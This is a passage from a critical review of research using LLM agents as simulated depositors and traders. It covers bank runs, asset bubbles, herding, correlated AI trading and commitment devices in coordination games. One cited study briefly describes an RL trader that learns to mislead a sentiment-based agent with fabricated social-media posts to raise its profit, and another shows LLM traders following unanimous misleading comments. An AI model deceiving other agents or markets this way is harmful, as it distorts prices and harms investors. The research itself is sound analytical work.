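The order of failures matches history, but the researchers built much of that order into the model. SVB starts with the highest default score, the most uninsured depositors and the lowest seizure threshold, and a script raises its score further. SVB also has few links to the regional bank. The withdrawal totals are less informative than they look because payouts are capped at 10 per cent a round. Any run that hits the cap every round ends at 30 per cent for SVB and 40 per cent for First Republic, the first multiples of 10 above their seizure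 thresholds. In the simulations with strong contagion, First Republic reached its threshold within about a day, while the real bank survived SVB by more than seven weeks.

Rajan and Ruaño also claim that the LLM's behaviour falls between the predictions of two standard theories. They say one of these theories implies that over 99 per cent of SVB's depositors would withdraw. But under their own formula, depositors withdraw when the bank's strength appears to be below 0.25, and they put SVB's strength at 0.93, so almost nobody should withdraw.

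They then ran 4,900 simulations, using 20 random seeds for each of 245 combinations of settings. They varied the number of links between banks' customers, the density of the network within each bank, and the spillover rate, which sets how strongly SVB's troubles raise the perceived risk of other banks. They report a tipping point at a spillover rate near 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives and above which it usually fails.

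| Links between banks | Network within banks | Spillover rate | Runs in which First Republic fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0% |
| None | None | 0.30 | 5% |
| None | Normal | 0 | 5% |
| Normal | None | 0 | 20% |
| Normal | Normal | 0 | 65% |
| Normal | Normal | 0.30 | 85% |

These results fit poorly with the tipping point, because with normal links and networks First Republic already fails in most runs without any spillover. Raising the spillover rate to 0.30 adds only four failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Links between customers have a clearer effect. With a spillover rate of 0.30 and a normal network, First Republic fails in 5 per cent of runs without these links and in every run with twice the normal number.

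The LLM made the decisions in the laboratory comparison and the detailed replay. Rajan and Ruaño don't make clear whether it also made them in the 4,900 runs. They distinguish these runs from the "full LLM runs", but also say that they repeated them with a heuristic rule, a formula that combines the bank's condition, neighbours' posts and recent withdrawals. With 150 depositors and 50 rounds, 4,900 runs could require almost 37 million LLM decisions, so the heuristic rule probably produced the tipping point and the table above.

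The heuristic rule gave the same order of failures and a similar tipping point, with slightly fewer withdrawals. Rajan and Ruaño reasonably conclude that the overall results come from the network and the banks' finances rather than from quirks of the LLM. But if a formula produces nearly the same run at almost no cost, a supervisor needs the LLM only to study effects the formula doesn't include, such as how depositors would react to the wording of an announcement.

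### Bubbles in simulated markets

People in experimental share markets often bid prices far above what a share is worth, even when they know its value. In the version in *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), cash earns 5 per cent per round and a share pays an average dividend of 0.7. The share is therefore worth 0.7/0.05 = 14, and the experimenters buy back every share for 14 at the end. Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six LLMs, using 20 copies of the LLM per market. The table shows typical distances from 14, calculated from their average squared errors.

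| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average market) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles followed by crashes. GPT-3.5 pushed the price up without a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro priced the shares too low. When the researchers put all six models in one market, one run in three produced a bubble, but with a lower peak than is usual among people. Henning and colleagues advise against using LLMs to replace people in such experiments, or even to pilot them.

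This advice is sound for the models they tested, but LLMs are not always too rational. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a different experiment, in which six traders forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The price in each round is

price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98, so a shared forecast of a high price produces a price almost as high.

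Five of the LLMs formed bubbles, three kept the price at or near 60, and the other seven made biased forecasts that never grew into a full bubble. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, matched people most closely. It formed a bubble in every run, while people formed one in five of six markets, and the bubbles reached a similar height. But its bubbles took about 7 rounds to form, compared with 16 for people, and about 9 rounds to lose half their value, compared with 3. A stress test based on this model would give banks and funds far too long to react to a crash.

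More capable models are not necessarily better stand-ins for people. The three LLMs that priced the asset almost correctly, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the more capable models. But Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning. Saxena and colleagues suggest that a bubble needs agents that can extrapolate a trend but can't work out the asset's value. A central bank that upgraded its LLM might therefore lose the human behaviour it wanted to study. Several of the stronger models also recognised the experiment, which makes any resemblance to people harder to interpret.

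### Changing strategy

Real investors also switch between trading styles. Technical traders follow price patterns, while fundamental traders study companies' accounts. Booms and busts tend to be larger when more people trade on price patterns. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM agents switch styles for the reasons that finance theory gives.

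In one study, researchers gave 32 agents the 2024 prices of five American shares and let them change style every ten trading days. For each of four traits, they described the trait in half of the agents' prompts and compared those agents with the rest. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen 2.5.

| Trait in the prompt | Expected behaviour | LLMs that showed it |
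|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the same style after a loss | All four |
| Herding | Switch to the more popular style | Qwen |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Switch to a style that has earned more | GPT-4o mini |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Switch to fundamentals when price and value diverge | None |

The herding result matters most for stress tests. Three of the four LLMs did not reliably follow the crowd even when the prompt described them as people who do. Qwen was the exception, but its result could be luck. Across the 12 tests of the three traits below loss aversion, there would be nearly a 40 per cent chance of at least one result as strong as Qwen's even if none of the traits had any effect.

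Simple rule-based traders passed all four tests, but their rules came from the same kind of theory as the tests, so this mainly confirms that the tests can detect the behaviour. Li and colleagues compared the LLMs with theory, not with real investors, so an LLM that failed to switch when prices and values diverged might still resemble the many people who never check a company's accounts. The experiment mostly shows that giving an agent a personality in the prompt does not reliably control its behaviour.

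### Too little variety

The most consistent failing of LLM agents is that they vary too little. Henning and colleagues found that LLM traders finished with more similar portfolios than human traders did, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that LLMs used a narrower range of forecasting strategies than people did. In the snow-shovel test, all 100 agents gave the same answer for about half of the combinations of political view and price rise.

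A simulation can miss a bank run if the language models standing in for depositors behave too much alike. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors. One will withdraw whatever happens, another will withdraw once one person has, another once two have, and so on. The first withdrawal sets off the next, and eventually all 100 depositors withdraw. If every depositor instead has the average threshold, and waits until about 50 others have withdrawn, nobody does.

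TwinMarket, the stock market simulation from which Itkin built a surrogate, uses data on real investors to make its agents varied. Yang and colleagues created 100 GPT-4o agents from the profiles and trades of 639 Chinese investors. Over five simulated months, the agents with the best returns traded less than those with the worst, a pattern also found among real small investors. The bottom half turned over 7 per cent of their holdings on average and lost 10.5 per cent, while the top tenth turned over 4 per cent and gained 6.7 per cent.

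This is one of the more convincing results for stand-ins, although the prompts included behavioural biases estimated from the real investors. Yang and colleagues also cite the simulation's extreme price moves, which are frequent, as they are in real markets. That is weaker evidence, because rule-based models have produced such moves since the 1990s.

Language models used as stand-ins for people are best at reproducing the direction of a human response. Like people, they withdraw more readily from weak banks, disapprove more of larger price rises and settle on a price more slowly in speculative markets. They are much less reliable at reproducing how many people react, how quickly they react and how much their reactions differ. Whether the models form bubbles or follow a crowd depends on the model and the prompt. A supervisor could use them to choose which announcements to test on real depositors,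 but should not use them without human data to estimate how much money would leave a bank.

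## Herding among AI traders

LLMs are poor stand-ins for people because they behave too much alike. But when the simulated agents replicate software that funds use, that similarity may itself be the danger.

Suppose 100 AI-run funds sell the same bond on the same morning. A few may have sold first, and the others may have copied them because they took the sales as a sign of trouble. The funds may instead have read the same report about the issuer and reached the same conclusion without looking at one another's trades. Or each fund may have a rule that cuts its holdings when prices become more volatile, so it has to sell regardless of its view of the bond. People call all three herding, and a record of the trades may look the same in each case.

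The cause matters because the remedies differ. Publishing trades a few hours late would slow down copying, but it would do nothing about funds that had all read the same report. If the funds used different AI models, they might interpret the report differently, but they would still sell together if they shared a risk limit. (The collusion that RL traders can learn is a separate problem, because it comes from finding out what is profitable against particular rivals.)

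### Copying other traders

Economists often reserve "herding" for copying. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) defines it as disregarding private information to follow the market. The literature it cites uses "spurious herding" for cases where traders act alike only because their information coincides, although prices fall just as far.

Researchers gave LLMs a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino ran in 2009 with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70 per cent of the time. Traders also see the past trades. One of them trades in each round, and a computer raises the price after a purchase or lowers it after a sale. Traders state in advance what they would do with each colour. A trader who would buy with either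 colour after most of the others have bought is herding.

In one version of the game, the price fully reflects past trades, so traders never profit from copying others. In the other, the computer sets prices as though there were only a 15 per cent chance that the asset's value had changed, so it moves the price too little. After two purchases the price is only 58. A trader who knows that nearly all purchases come from informed people should value the asset at about 69 even with a blue signal, and should therefore buy. The table shows the results for this version.

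| Share of decisions | Finance professionals | LLMs | LLMs with instructions on when to herd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Herded | 6% | 0% | 47% |
| Herding would have been profitable | 40% | 37% | 82% |

The LLMs never herded in the other version either, while people did so in about 5 per cent of decisions. Hansen and Lee estimated the human herding figures by simulation, because the 2009 paper did not report them in this form. They conclude that trading on AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles.

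However, the LLMs avoided herding by making a mistake. In one session, after four purchases and one sale, the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as though nobody had traded. The correct values were 96 and 83, so with a blue signal it would have sold the asset for 62 when it was worth 83. Such mistakes reduced the LLMs' expected profit to an average of about 4 lire, the game's currency, compared with 15 for the LLMs that received instructions.

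The instructions told the LLMs when herding was the best choice, so this part of the experiment mostly shows that they can follow advice. Even then, they passed up many chances to herd. But a trading firm would try to make its agents as profitable as possible, and in this game that means teaching them to herd. Better models might also work out when to herd without being told. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, all far behind current models, so their reassuring result may weaken as AI improves.

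Hansen and Lee also simulated 100 rounds of trading using the behaviour they had measured. In a typical run, the instructed LLMs brought the price to its true value faster than people or the other LLMs did. Occasionally, though, a few wrong signals at the start led traders to copy one another, and the price never recovered. These occasional failures, which are the main concern of a stress test, kept the average error from going to zero even though the median error did.

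Another variation made red the good signal and green the bad one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, so a quarter of all decisions were the opposite of what the signal implied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. Under Hansen and Lee's definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not herding, since each agent responded to its own signal. But if many funds had used this model and received the same signal, they would all have made the same wrong trade.

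The main limit of the experiment is that each agent had its own signal, so agents that ignored one another traded differently. Hansen and Lee suggest that reliance on private information could make market reactions more varied, but if AI-run funds all read the same news, they could ignore one another and still all sell at once.

### Responding alike to the same information

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied what happens when agents share information. They divide each agent's trade into two parts:

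trade = λ × (true value − price) + *r*

The first part pushes the price towards the asset's true value, and λ measures how strongly. Ross and colleagues call the remainder, *r*, non-corrective. It covers reactions to recent trends, volatility and analysts' opinions, as well as noise. It can still be sensible, since an analyst's opinion may contain useful information.

If the agents' non-corrective actions are independent, some buy while others sell and the actions mostly cancel out. If they are correlated, part of them remains however many agents there are. With *N* agents, the variance of the average non-corrective action is

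(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as *N* grows, but the second does not, so ρσ² is a floor.

Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies that ρ is about 0.48. The table compares this with independent agents.

| Number of agents | Variance with ρ = 0.48 | Variance if independent |
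|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Two independent agents would have a variance of 0.0105, close to the floor. A market with any number of these LLMs would therefore have about as much non-corrective trading, relative to its size, as one with two independent traders. The formula is ordinary statistics and would hold for people too. The important question is whether ρ is higher for AI systems than for the traders they replace, but Ross and colleagues did not measure ρ for people.

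To estimate ρ, the researchers gave seven LLMs the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part of each LLM's trades that the gap explained, and compared what was left for all 21 pairs of LLMs. The remaining trades were more alike in pairs with higher average capability. Average capability and whether the two LLMs came from the same company together explained 48 per cent of the variation in similarity across pairs when capability was measured one way and 58 per cent when it was measured another way, though coming from the same company made no significant difference.

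The sample is small, and the 21 pairs are not independent because each LLM appears in six of them. One unusual LLM could therefore affect the whole result. GPT-5.4 nano also ranks very differently on the two measures of capability, scoring near the bottom on a test of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and near the top in users' ratings. The appendix lists eight LLMs rather than seven.

The trend may also have a less worrying explanation. Weak LLMs may give more random answers, and random answers cannot correlate strongly with anything. Averaging five answers reduces this randomness but does not remove it. Capable LLMs could then look more alike because they respond more consistently to trends and analysts' views. Their trades would still be correlated, but their lower noise might reduce σ² by enough to offset the higher ρ. Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor depends on both, but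 they report only how the correlation changes with capability, so they have not shown that the floor is higher for more capable LLMs.

### Better prices until the news is wrong

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single asset. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. LLM agents traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The LLM agents saw a noisy estimate of the true value. Each market used copies of only one LLM: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The researchers ran each set-up five times.

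The price followed the true value more closely as LLMs replaced noise traders. Agreement between agents is useful here because they agree on something true. When all the traders were LLMs, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini, 1.7 for Haiku and 2.1 for Sonnet. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but did worst because it traded more cautiously when it saw a gap between price and value.

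In the next experiment, every agent read eight comments each round. When the comments were a neutral mix, the LLMs still tracked the true value well, although volatility rose as they made up more of the market. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. When the true value rose to 120, an agent that believed them would have estimated it at about 92 to 96 and sold at a price of 100 when it should have bought.

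Adding LLMs now made prices less accurate. In markets where all the traders were LLMs, average errors reached five to seven times those in a market with only noise traders. Haiku traded in the right direction 54 per cent of the time, Gemini 2.0 Flash (used here instead of Flash-Lite) 68 per cent and Sonnet 42 per cent. With neutral comments, all three had always traded in the right direction.

The experiment shows that a shared source of information can turn LLMs from a stabilising influence into a destabilising one, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to real markets. The comments were unanimous, continued for all 100 rounds and included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures whether LLMs follow instructions. The simulation had no well-informed traders who ignored the comments and bought the underpriced asset. Ross and colleagues ran each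 set-up only three times. They also never put different LLMs in the same market, so they did not test how the correlation they measured between LLMs would affect prices.

Still, milder versions of this problem seem plausible. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, one study found that models copy analysts' ratings when their prompts include them. In another study, an RL trader that controlled posts on a simulated social network learned to mislead an agent that traded on sentiment and raised its own profit by about 50 percent. Someone could therefore profit from supplying the misleading comments.

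Shared beliefs may also affect AI traders' actions more than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that LLM agents' stated expectations translate more directly into trades than people's do. A person who expects prices to fall may still do nothing for a week. When many investors take different amounts of time to act on the same bad news, their sales are spread out and the market has time to find buyers.

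### One LLM with several strategies

Agents that use the same LLM do not necessarily trade alike. Lopez-Lira put eight GPT-4o agents in a simulated stock market and instructed two each to act as ordinary investors, optimists, speculators and market makers. The agents kept to their assigned strategies, even when this lost them money. A developer's instructions may therefore matter as much as the choice of LLM. A thousand funds may be more likely to provide both buyers and sellers if their instructions differ than if they all use the same standard ones.

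The shares in Lopez-Lira's market were worth 28. When trading began at 14, the price rose towards 28 within 15 rounds, but when trading began at 56, the price stayed far too high. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents were better at correcting prices that were too low. The design may have caused some of the difference, because the market had two optimists and no pessimists, and no agent could sell shares it did not own.

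Lopez-Lira warns that agents built on similar LLMs could destabilise a market by responding alike, but the experiments do not measure how closely the agents' trades were correlated. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* nevertheless cites the work as showing that similar prompts produced correlated behaviour. The results are better evidence that different instructions can make copies of one LLM behave differently.

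### Selling because of the same rule

Funds can also sell together without sharing an opinion. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another survey, describes how AI agents with similar stop-loss orders, which sell automatically at a set price, could all leave a market at once. It presents this as plausible, not as something researchers have observed.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) models such selling in wealth management. Each client has an AI assistant that forms views on 20 large American companies, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. The assistants are formulas, not LLMs. The model resamples real share returns from 1990 to 2022 and adds the effect of the assistants' trades on prices. Kohli set the correlation between different providers' views at 0.48, taken from the floor that Ross and colleagues estimated.

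The model first asks how many independent opinions the assistants represent. The average correlation between two clients' views is

(1 − *h*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × *H*]

where ρ is the correlation between providers and *h* is the share of the variation in views that is personal to each client. *H* measures the concentration of providers and is the sum of their squared market shares. One provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes *H* about 0.66. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4, so the correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) = 0.49. With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent investors is 1/0.49, or about 2.0.

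Ten providers of equal size would raise the effective number of investors only to 3.1, and an unlimited number of small ones would raise it to 3.5. The personal share *h*, whose value is assumed, matters more. The effective number of investors rises from 1.5 to 12 as *h* goes from 0.2 to 0.9, the range Kohli uses elsewhere in the paper.

In Kohli's model, AI assistants' similar views cause crowding in individual shares but hardly affect the market as a whole, even with only two effective investors. If every assistant prefers one oil company to another, clients sell the second and buy the first. Both share prices move, but little money leaves the market.

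Market-wide selling comes mainly from automatic risk rules. Half of the assistants have a volatility target. For a client with 60 per cent of their money in shares, the target is 12 per cent a year. If the portfolio's estimated volatility rises to 18 per cent, the rule multiplies the shareholding by 12/18, cutting it from 60 to 40 per cent of the portfolio. All the assistants estimate volatility in the same way, so many of them sell on the same day, and their sales make prices even more volatile. Thirty per cent of assistants halve a client's holdings after a loss of 15 per cent. Clients also consult their assistants more often after large price moves, so more trades happen at the same time.

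Kohli measures the damage by how far the assistants' trades push the market down in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, and calls this synchronized liquidation at risk, or tail liquidation for short. It was 0.6 per cent when assistants managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.4 per cent when they managed 5 per cent and 2.2 per cent when they managed 15 per cent. It grew roughly with the square root of their market share, as the model's formula for price effects implies. The levels are imprecise, since another set of runs with a 5 per cent share gave 1.95 per cent.

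Speed greatly increases tail liquidation. Kohli compared the assistants with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views and rules but reviewed each client only once a month, on staggered dates. Tail liquidation was 1.5 to 1.9 times as high with the assistants. Overall volatility barely changed, so a supervisor who watched only volatility would miss the increase.

The rules do the most harm in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with assistants managing 10 per cent of the market, the market's total fall was 8.6 percentage points larger. In a replay of the 2008 crash, the final fall was 1.5 points smaller. The assistants sold early and bought back before the market reached its lowest point, although their selling pushed prices lower along the way.

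### What reduces the selling

Kohli tested several remedies with assistants managing 5 per cent of the market, repeating the same simulated economies with and without each one.

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers instead of one dominant provider | No measurable change |
| Views twice as personal (*h* = 0.8) | +6% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Daily cap on the assistants' combined trading after heavy flows | −35% |
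| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, daily cap and different settings together | −63% |

Most of the combined remedy's effect comes from varying the risk settings. One client's assistant might start selling when volatility reaches 12 per cent and another's at 15 per cent, and some might react to new data more slowly. Each client is still protected, but the assistants no longer all sell at the same time. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients, and it cut tail liquidation by 59 to 70 per cent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

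The best remedy depends on which rules the assistants follow, so a supervisor would need to know those rules before choosing one. When every assistant used a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail liquidation by 65 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for slower trading. When every assistant instead sold after a set loss, slower trading cut tail liquidation by 34 per cent, and varying the settings made no clear difference.

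Adding random noise to the assistants' views to try to make them less alike made outcomes worse. With the most noise, clients' portfolios turned over 11 times a year instead of about once, tail liquidation rose by 12 per cent, and clients were worse off.

Kohli also proposes an index that a supervisor could use to monitor the danger:

index = 10,000 × *Y* × σ × √*s* / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, *s* is the typical size of the assistants' combined net trading as a share of daily volume, and *Y* measures how strongly trades move prices. κ measures how much additional selling each price fall causes, much like *m* in the two-bank fire sale. If *Y* is 1, σ is 1 per cent, *s* is 0.04 and κ is 0, the index is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20. If *s* rises to 0.16, the index doubles to 40.

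Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each of 240 simulated economies and used it to predict tail liquidation in the second half. In the 80 economies held back for testing, the index explained 56 per cent of the variation. The assistants' market share explained 23 per cent and the concentration of providers explained none. Leaving out κ made no difference, because feedback was weak in these economies. The test favours the index because its formula comes from the model that generated the data. It would work as well in a real market only if trades there moved prices in a similar way.

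These results come from one author's preprint, and the risk rules are assumptions. Kohli based the rules on strategies that investment funds already use, but nobody has data showing that half of AI assistants have a volatility target or that they all estimate volatility in the same way. An LLM might also recommend ignoring a rule in a crisis, which Kohli's assistants cannot do.

The finding on providers follows partly from how the model works. A client's provider affects the assistant's views but not its risk rules, so changing providers cannot spread out the selling those rules cause. If each AI company supplied its own default risk settings, ten companies would bring some of the variety that halved tail liquidation. A supervisor should therefore find out who chooses the settings before concluding that the number of providers doesn't matter.

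### Where the studies disagree

Hansen and Lee found little copying among LLMs, and Ross and colleagues found that LLMs responded similarly to shared information. Both findings can be true, because an agent that ignores other traders may still respond to the same news. The studies do seem to conflict over whether LLMs defer to others. Hansen and Lee's agents ignored evidence from other people's trades, while Ross and colleagues' agents accepted other people's opinions even when they were wrong.

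One possible explanation is that the LLMs responded to conclusions stated in words but failed to draw their own from a list of trades. Hansen and Lee's agents did herd once their instructions told them when to. A researcher could test this explanation by giving the same agents the same information in both forms. If it is right, AI traders may be less likely than people to follow a falling price but more likely to follow an article about it. However, the studies used different LLMs, and the newer ones may simply have behaved differently.

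Studies disagree more directly about how alike different LLMs are. Saxena and colleagues found that LLMs behaved very differently, with some forming bubbles and others pricing an asset almost correctly. They suggest that AI-populated markets looked stable in earlier experiments partly because those experiments included too few kinds of agent. Ross and colleagues found that capable LLMs behave alike even when they come from different companies. However, their measure leaves out some important differences because it removes each LLM's usual response to mispricing before comparing them. Two LLMs could therefore have highly correlated non-corrective trades even if one corrected wrong prices much more strongly than the other.

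Kohli differs from Ross and colleagues on whether similar views can cause a crash. The market of Ross and colleagues has only one asset, so agents that all turn pessimistic must push down the whole market. In Kohli's market, they usually switch between shares. But when Kohli gave every assistant the same false bad news about the whole market, prices fell by about 1.2 per cent, whether one provider dominated or ten were the same size. The disagreement is therefore about how often AI traders turn against all assets at once, which is probably more common in a crisis than in the calm periods that make up most of the data.

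Prices fell by 0.19 per cent when the false news reached only one of Kohli's ten equal providers, but by 1.05 per cent when it reached only the dominant provider, which had 80 per cent of clients. More providers would therefore limit the damage from a fault at one company, even if they did nothing about risk rules or false news that reached everyone.

None of these experiments shows how much AI agents herd in real markets. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that applied standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents. One such measure compares the share of investors buying a stock with the share expected if they traded independently. Even this measure would show only that the agents had traded together. To find out why, a researcher would also need to know what each agent had read and which risk rules it had to follow.

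## Runs and failed coordination among AI agents

Depositors in a bank run may all believe that the bank is sound and still withdraw, because each expects the others to. Runs therefore differ from sell-offs in which traders all believe that an asset is overpriced.

### A run on a ten-person bank

*Experimental Evidence of Bank Runs as Pure Coordination Failures* (Arifovic, Jiang and Xu, 2011) uses a laboratory game to show how a run happens. In one version, ten people each have a deposit of 1 in a bank. Anyone who withdraws early receives 1.54 for as long as the bank has money. Whatever is left then doubles, and those who waited share it equally. If *e* people withdraw early, each person who waits receives 2 × (10 − 1.54*e*)/(10 − *e*), or nothing if the bank has run out.

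| People who withdraw | Each of them receives | Each person who waits receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.00 | – |

A depositor who expects two others to withdraw should wait, since waiting would pay 1.73 and withdrawing 1.54. A depositor who expects five others to withdraw should withdraw too, since waiting would pay only 0.92. All ten get 2 each if they share the first expectation and wait, but only 1 each if they share the second and withdraw, even though nothing is wrong with the bank's investments. The second outcome is a coordination failure because each depositor's choice makes sense given what the others do, but they would all have done better if they had all waited.

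In this version, waiting pays only if at least 70 per cent of the group waits. The researchers varied that share by changing the early payout, and tested eight groups of ten students in Canada and China. No group had a run when the required share was 50 per cent or less, and every group had one when it was 80 per cent or more. At 70 per cent, six of the eight had a run.

Larger groups can be more prone to runs. In *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment*, Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) found that at 70 per cent, five of the 12 ten-person groups ran, compared with all eight groups of 78 to 90 people. At 50 per cent, no group of either size ran.

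### Three games for LLM agents

Fu and colleagues built FRAIL, a set of three simulated financial games, to find out whether LLM agents fall into the same trap.

In the bank-run game, 15 depositors have about 1 each in a bank and can withdraw in any of 12 rounds. A depositor who withdraws gets 1 per unit deposited, and one who stays to the end gets 1.114 if the bank survives. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, which pay 1.131 per unit at maturity but only 0.85 if sold early. After each round, the program checks whether the remaining assets will cover what the bank owes. The bank can survive withdrawals of up to 8.48 units. If nine depositors leave, it must sell 9.27 of its long-term assets. The remaining assets will pay 6.57, but the bank owes the other six depositors 6.68, so it fails.

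The debt-rollover game has one borrower and eight creditors. Two creditors' loans come due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, and those creditors can demand payment or extend the loan by a round. The borrower has almost no cash, and its first assets mature in round 4.

In the crowdfunding game, 15 backers have nine rounds to make at least 14 pledges of 1 each. If the project doesn't launch, they get their money back without interest.

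Fu and colleagues ran each game five times with each of seven LLMs. The table shows how many of the five runs failed.

| LLM | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding | Bank run with a depositor coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
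| MiniMax-M3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 77% | 83% | 23% | 26% |

Results varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek's depositors never brought down the bank, but its creditors bankrupted the borrower every time. The figures for single models are imprecise because each cell had only five runs. A model that failed five times out of five could have a true failure rate as low as 57 per cent.

Crowdfunding failed less often than the bank because a backer who waits leaves the project no worse off, while each early withdrawal forces the bank to sell assets at a loss.

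### Three ways to commit

Fu and colleagues then let the agents make commitments, which the program enforced by blocking committed money from leaving.

With paid commitments, the bank offers chosen depositors a bonus for staying for a set time, which it pays only if it survives. With unpaid agreements, the bank asks depositors to promise to stay, and those who sign can leave after one round's notice. With coalitions, depositors organise themselves. Members can see who else has joined and how much money they have committed, and can vote to publish the total. Leaving a coalition takes several rounds in the bank-run game, and a member who leaves can't rejoin. In the other two games, the borrower or the project's founder takes the bank's place.

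| Failures out of 35 runs | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| Paid commitments | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Unpaid agreements | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Coalitions | 9 | 15 | 5 |

Each bonus a bank promises its depositors adds to its debts, a cost the other methods avoid. If the bank promises five depositors 0.05 each, it can survive 7.33 units of withdrawals instead of 8.48. The banks therefore made few offers.

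Coalitions and unpaid agreements look almost equally effective against bank runs, differing by one failure. But in a harsher version of the games, which Fu and colleagues ran with four of the models, coalitions saved 15 of 20 banks and unpaid agreements saved six. The order reversed for debt rollover, where unpaid agreements saved 16 of 20 borrowers and coalitions saved five.

Timing probably explains the reversal. Every depositor can leave the bank in round 1, so the bank needs many of them to commit at once, and coalitions grew fastest. The borrower mainly needs commitments from the few creditors whose loans come due before round 4, and it can approach them directly. Of the 29 borrowers that failed without commitments, 26 failed before their first assets matured.

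In crowdfunding, payments produced the most launches, but the average launch came in round 3.3, compared with round 1.3 for coalitions. Coalitions gave the highest total payoff because backers' money sat idle for less time.

Much of the improvement in bank runs is mechanical, because if depositors lock in 6.52 units, withdrawals cannot reach the limit, however frightened everyone else is. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 units in the first round. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether LLM agents will join a coalition, which depended heavily on the model. Coalitions prevented all 17 failures with five of the LLMs but only one of ten with the two GPT models. They also had some calming effect, since depositors outside a coalition reported a withdrawal probability of around 20 per cent, while without commitments it rose towards 53 per cent. But the commitments also gave agents more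 recent information about the bank, and Fu and colleagues did not test the effect of that information separately.

Similar arrangements can help people. In a laboratory experiment by Kiss (2022), letting depositors move their money to a priority account reduced bank runs.

### Whether AI depositors run more than people

The 77 per cent figure does not estimate how often a real bank would fail, because Fu and colleagues chose parameters that let the bank survive if depositors cooperate but make failure likely if they don't. The bank also cannot borrow or suspend withdrawals. *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, a 2026 study, examines nearly 4,000 American runs between 1863 and 1934, most of which did not cause the bank to fail.

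The program uses the withdrawal probabilities that agents report to decide at random who withdraws, which may add to the failures. If every depositor reports only a 7 per cent chance of withdrawing in each of the 12 rounds, an average of 58 per cent (1 − 0.93¹²) will have left by the end, which is enough to make the bank fail. But reported probabilities rose far above 7 per cent, so the random draws cannot explain most of the runs. The prompt may also contribute, because it includes a reminder that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk.

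FRAIL had no human players, so it cannot show that LLMs are more prone to runs than people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 comparisons of LLMs and people in strategic games, but none is a bank run. Evidence from a related game suggests the opposite. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that LLMs coordinated much better than people in minimum-effort games, where everyone's reward depends on whoever contributes least.

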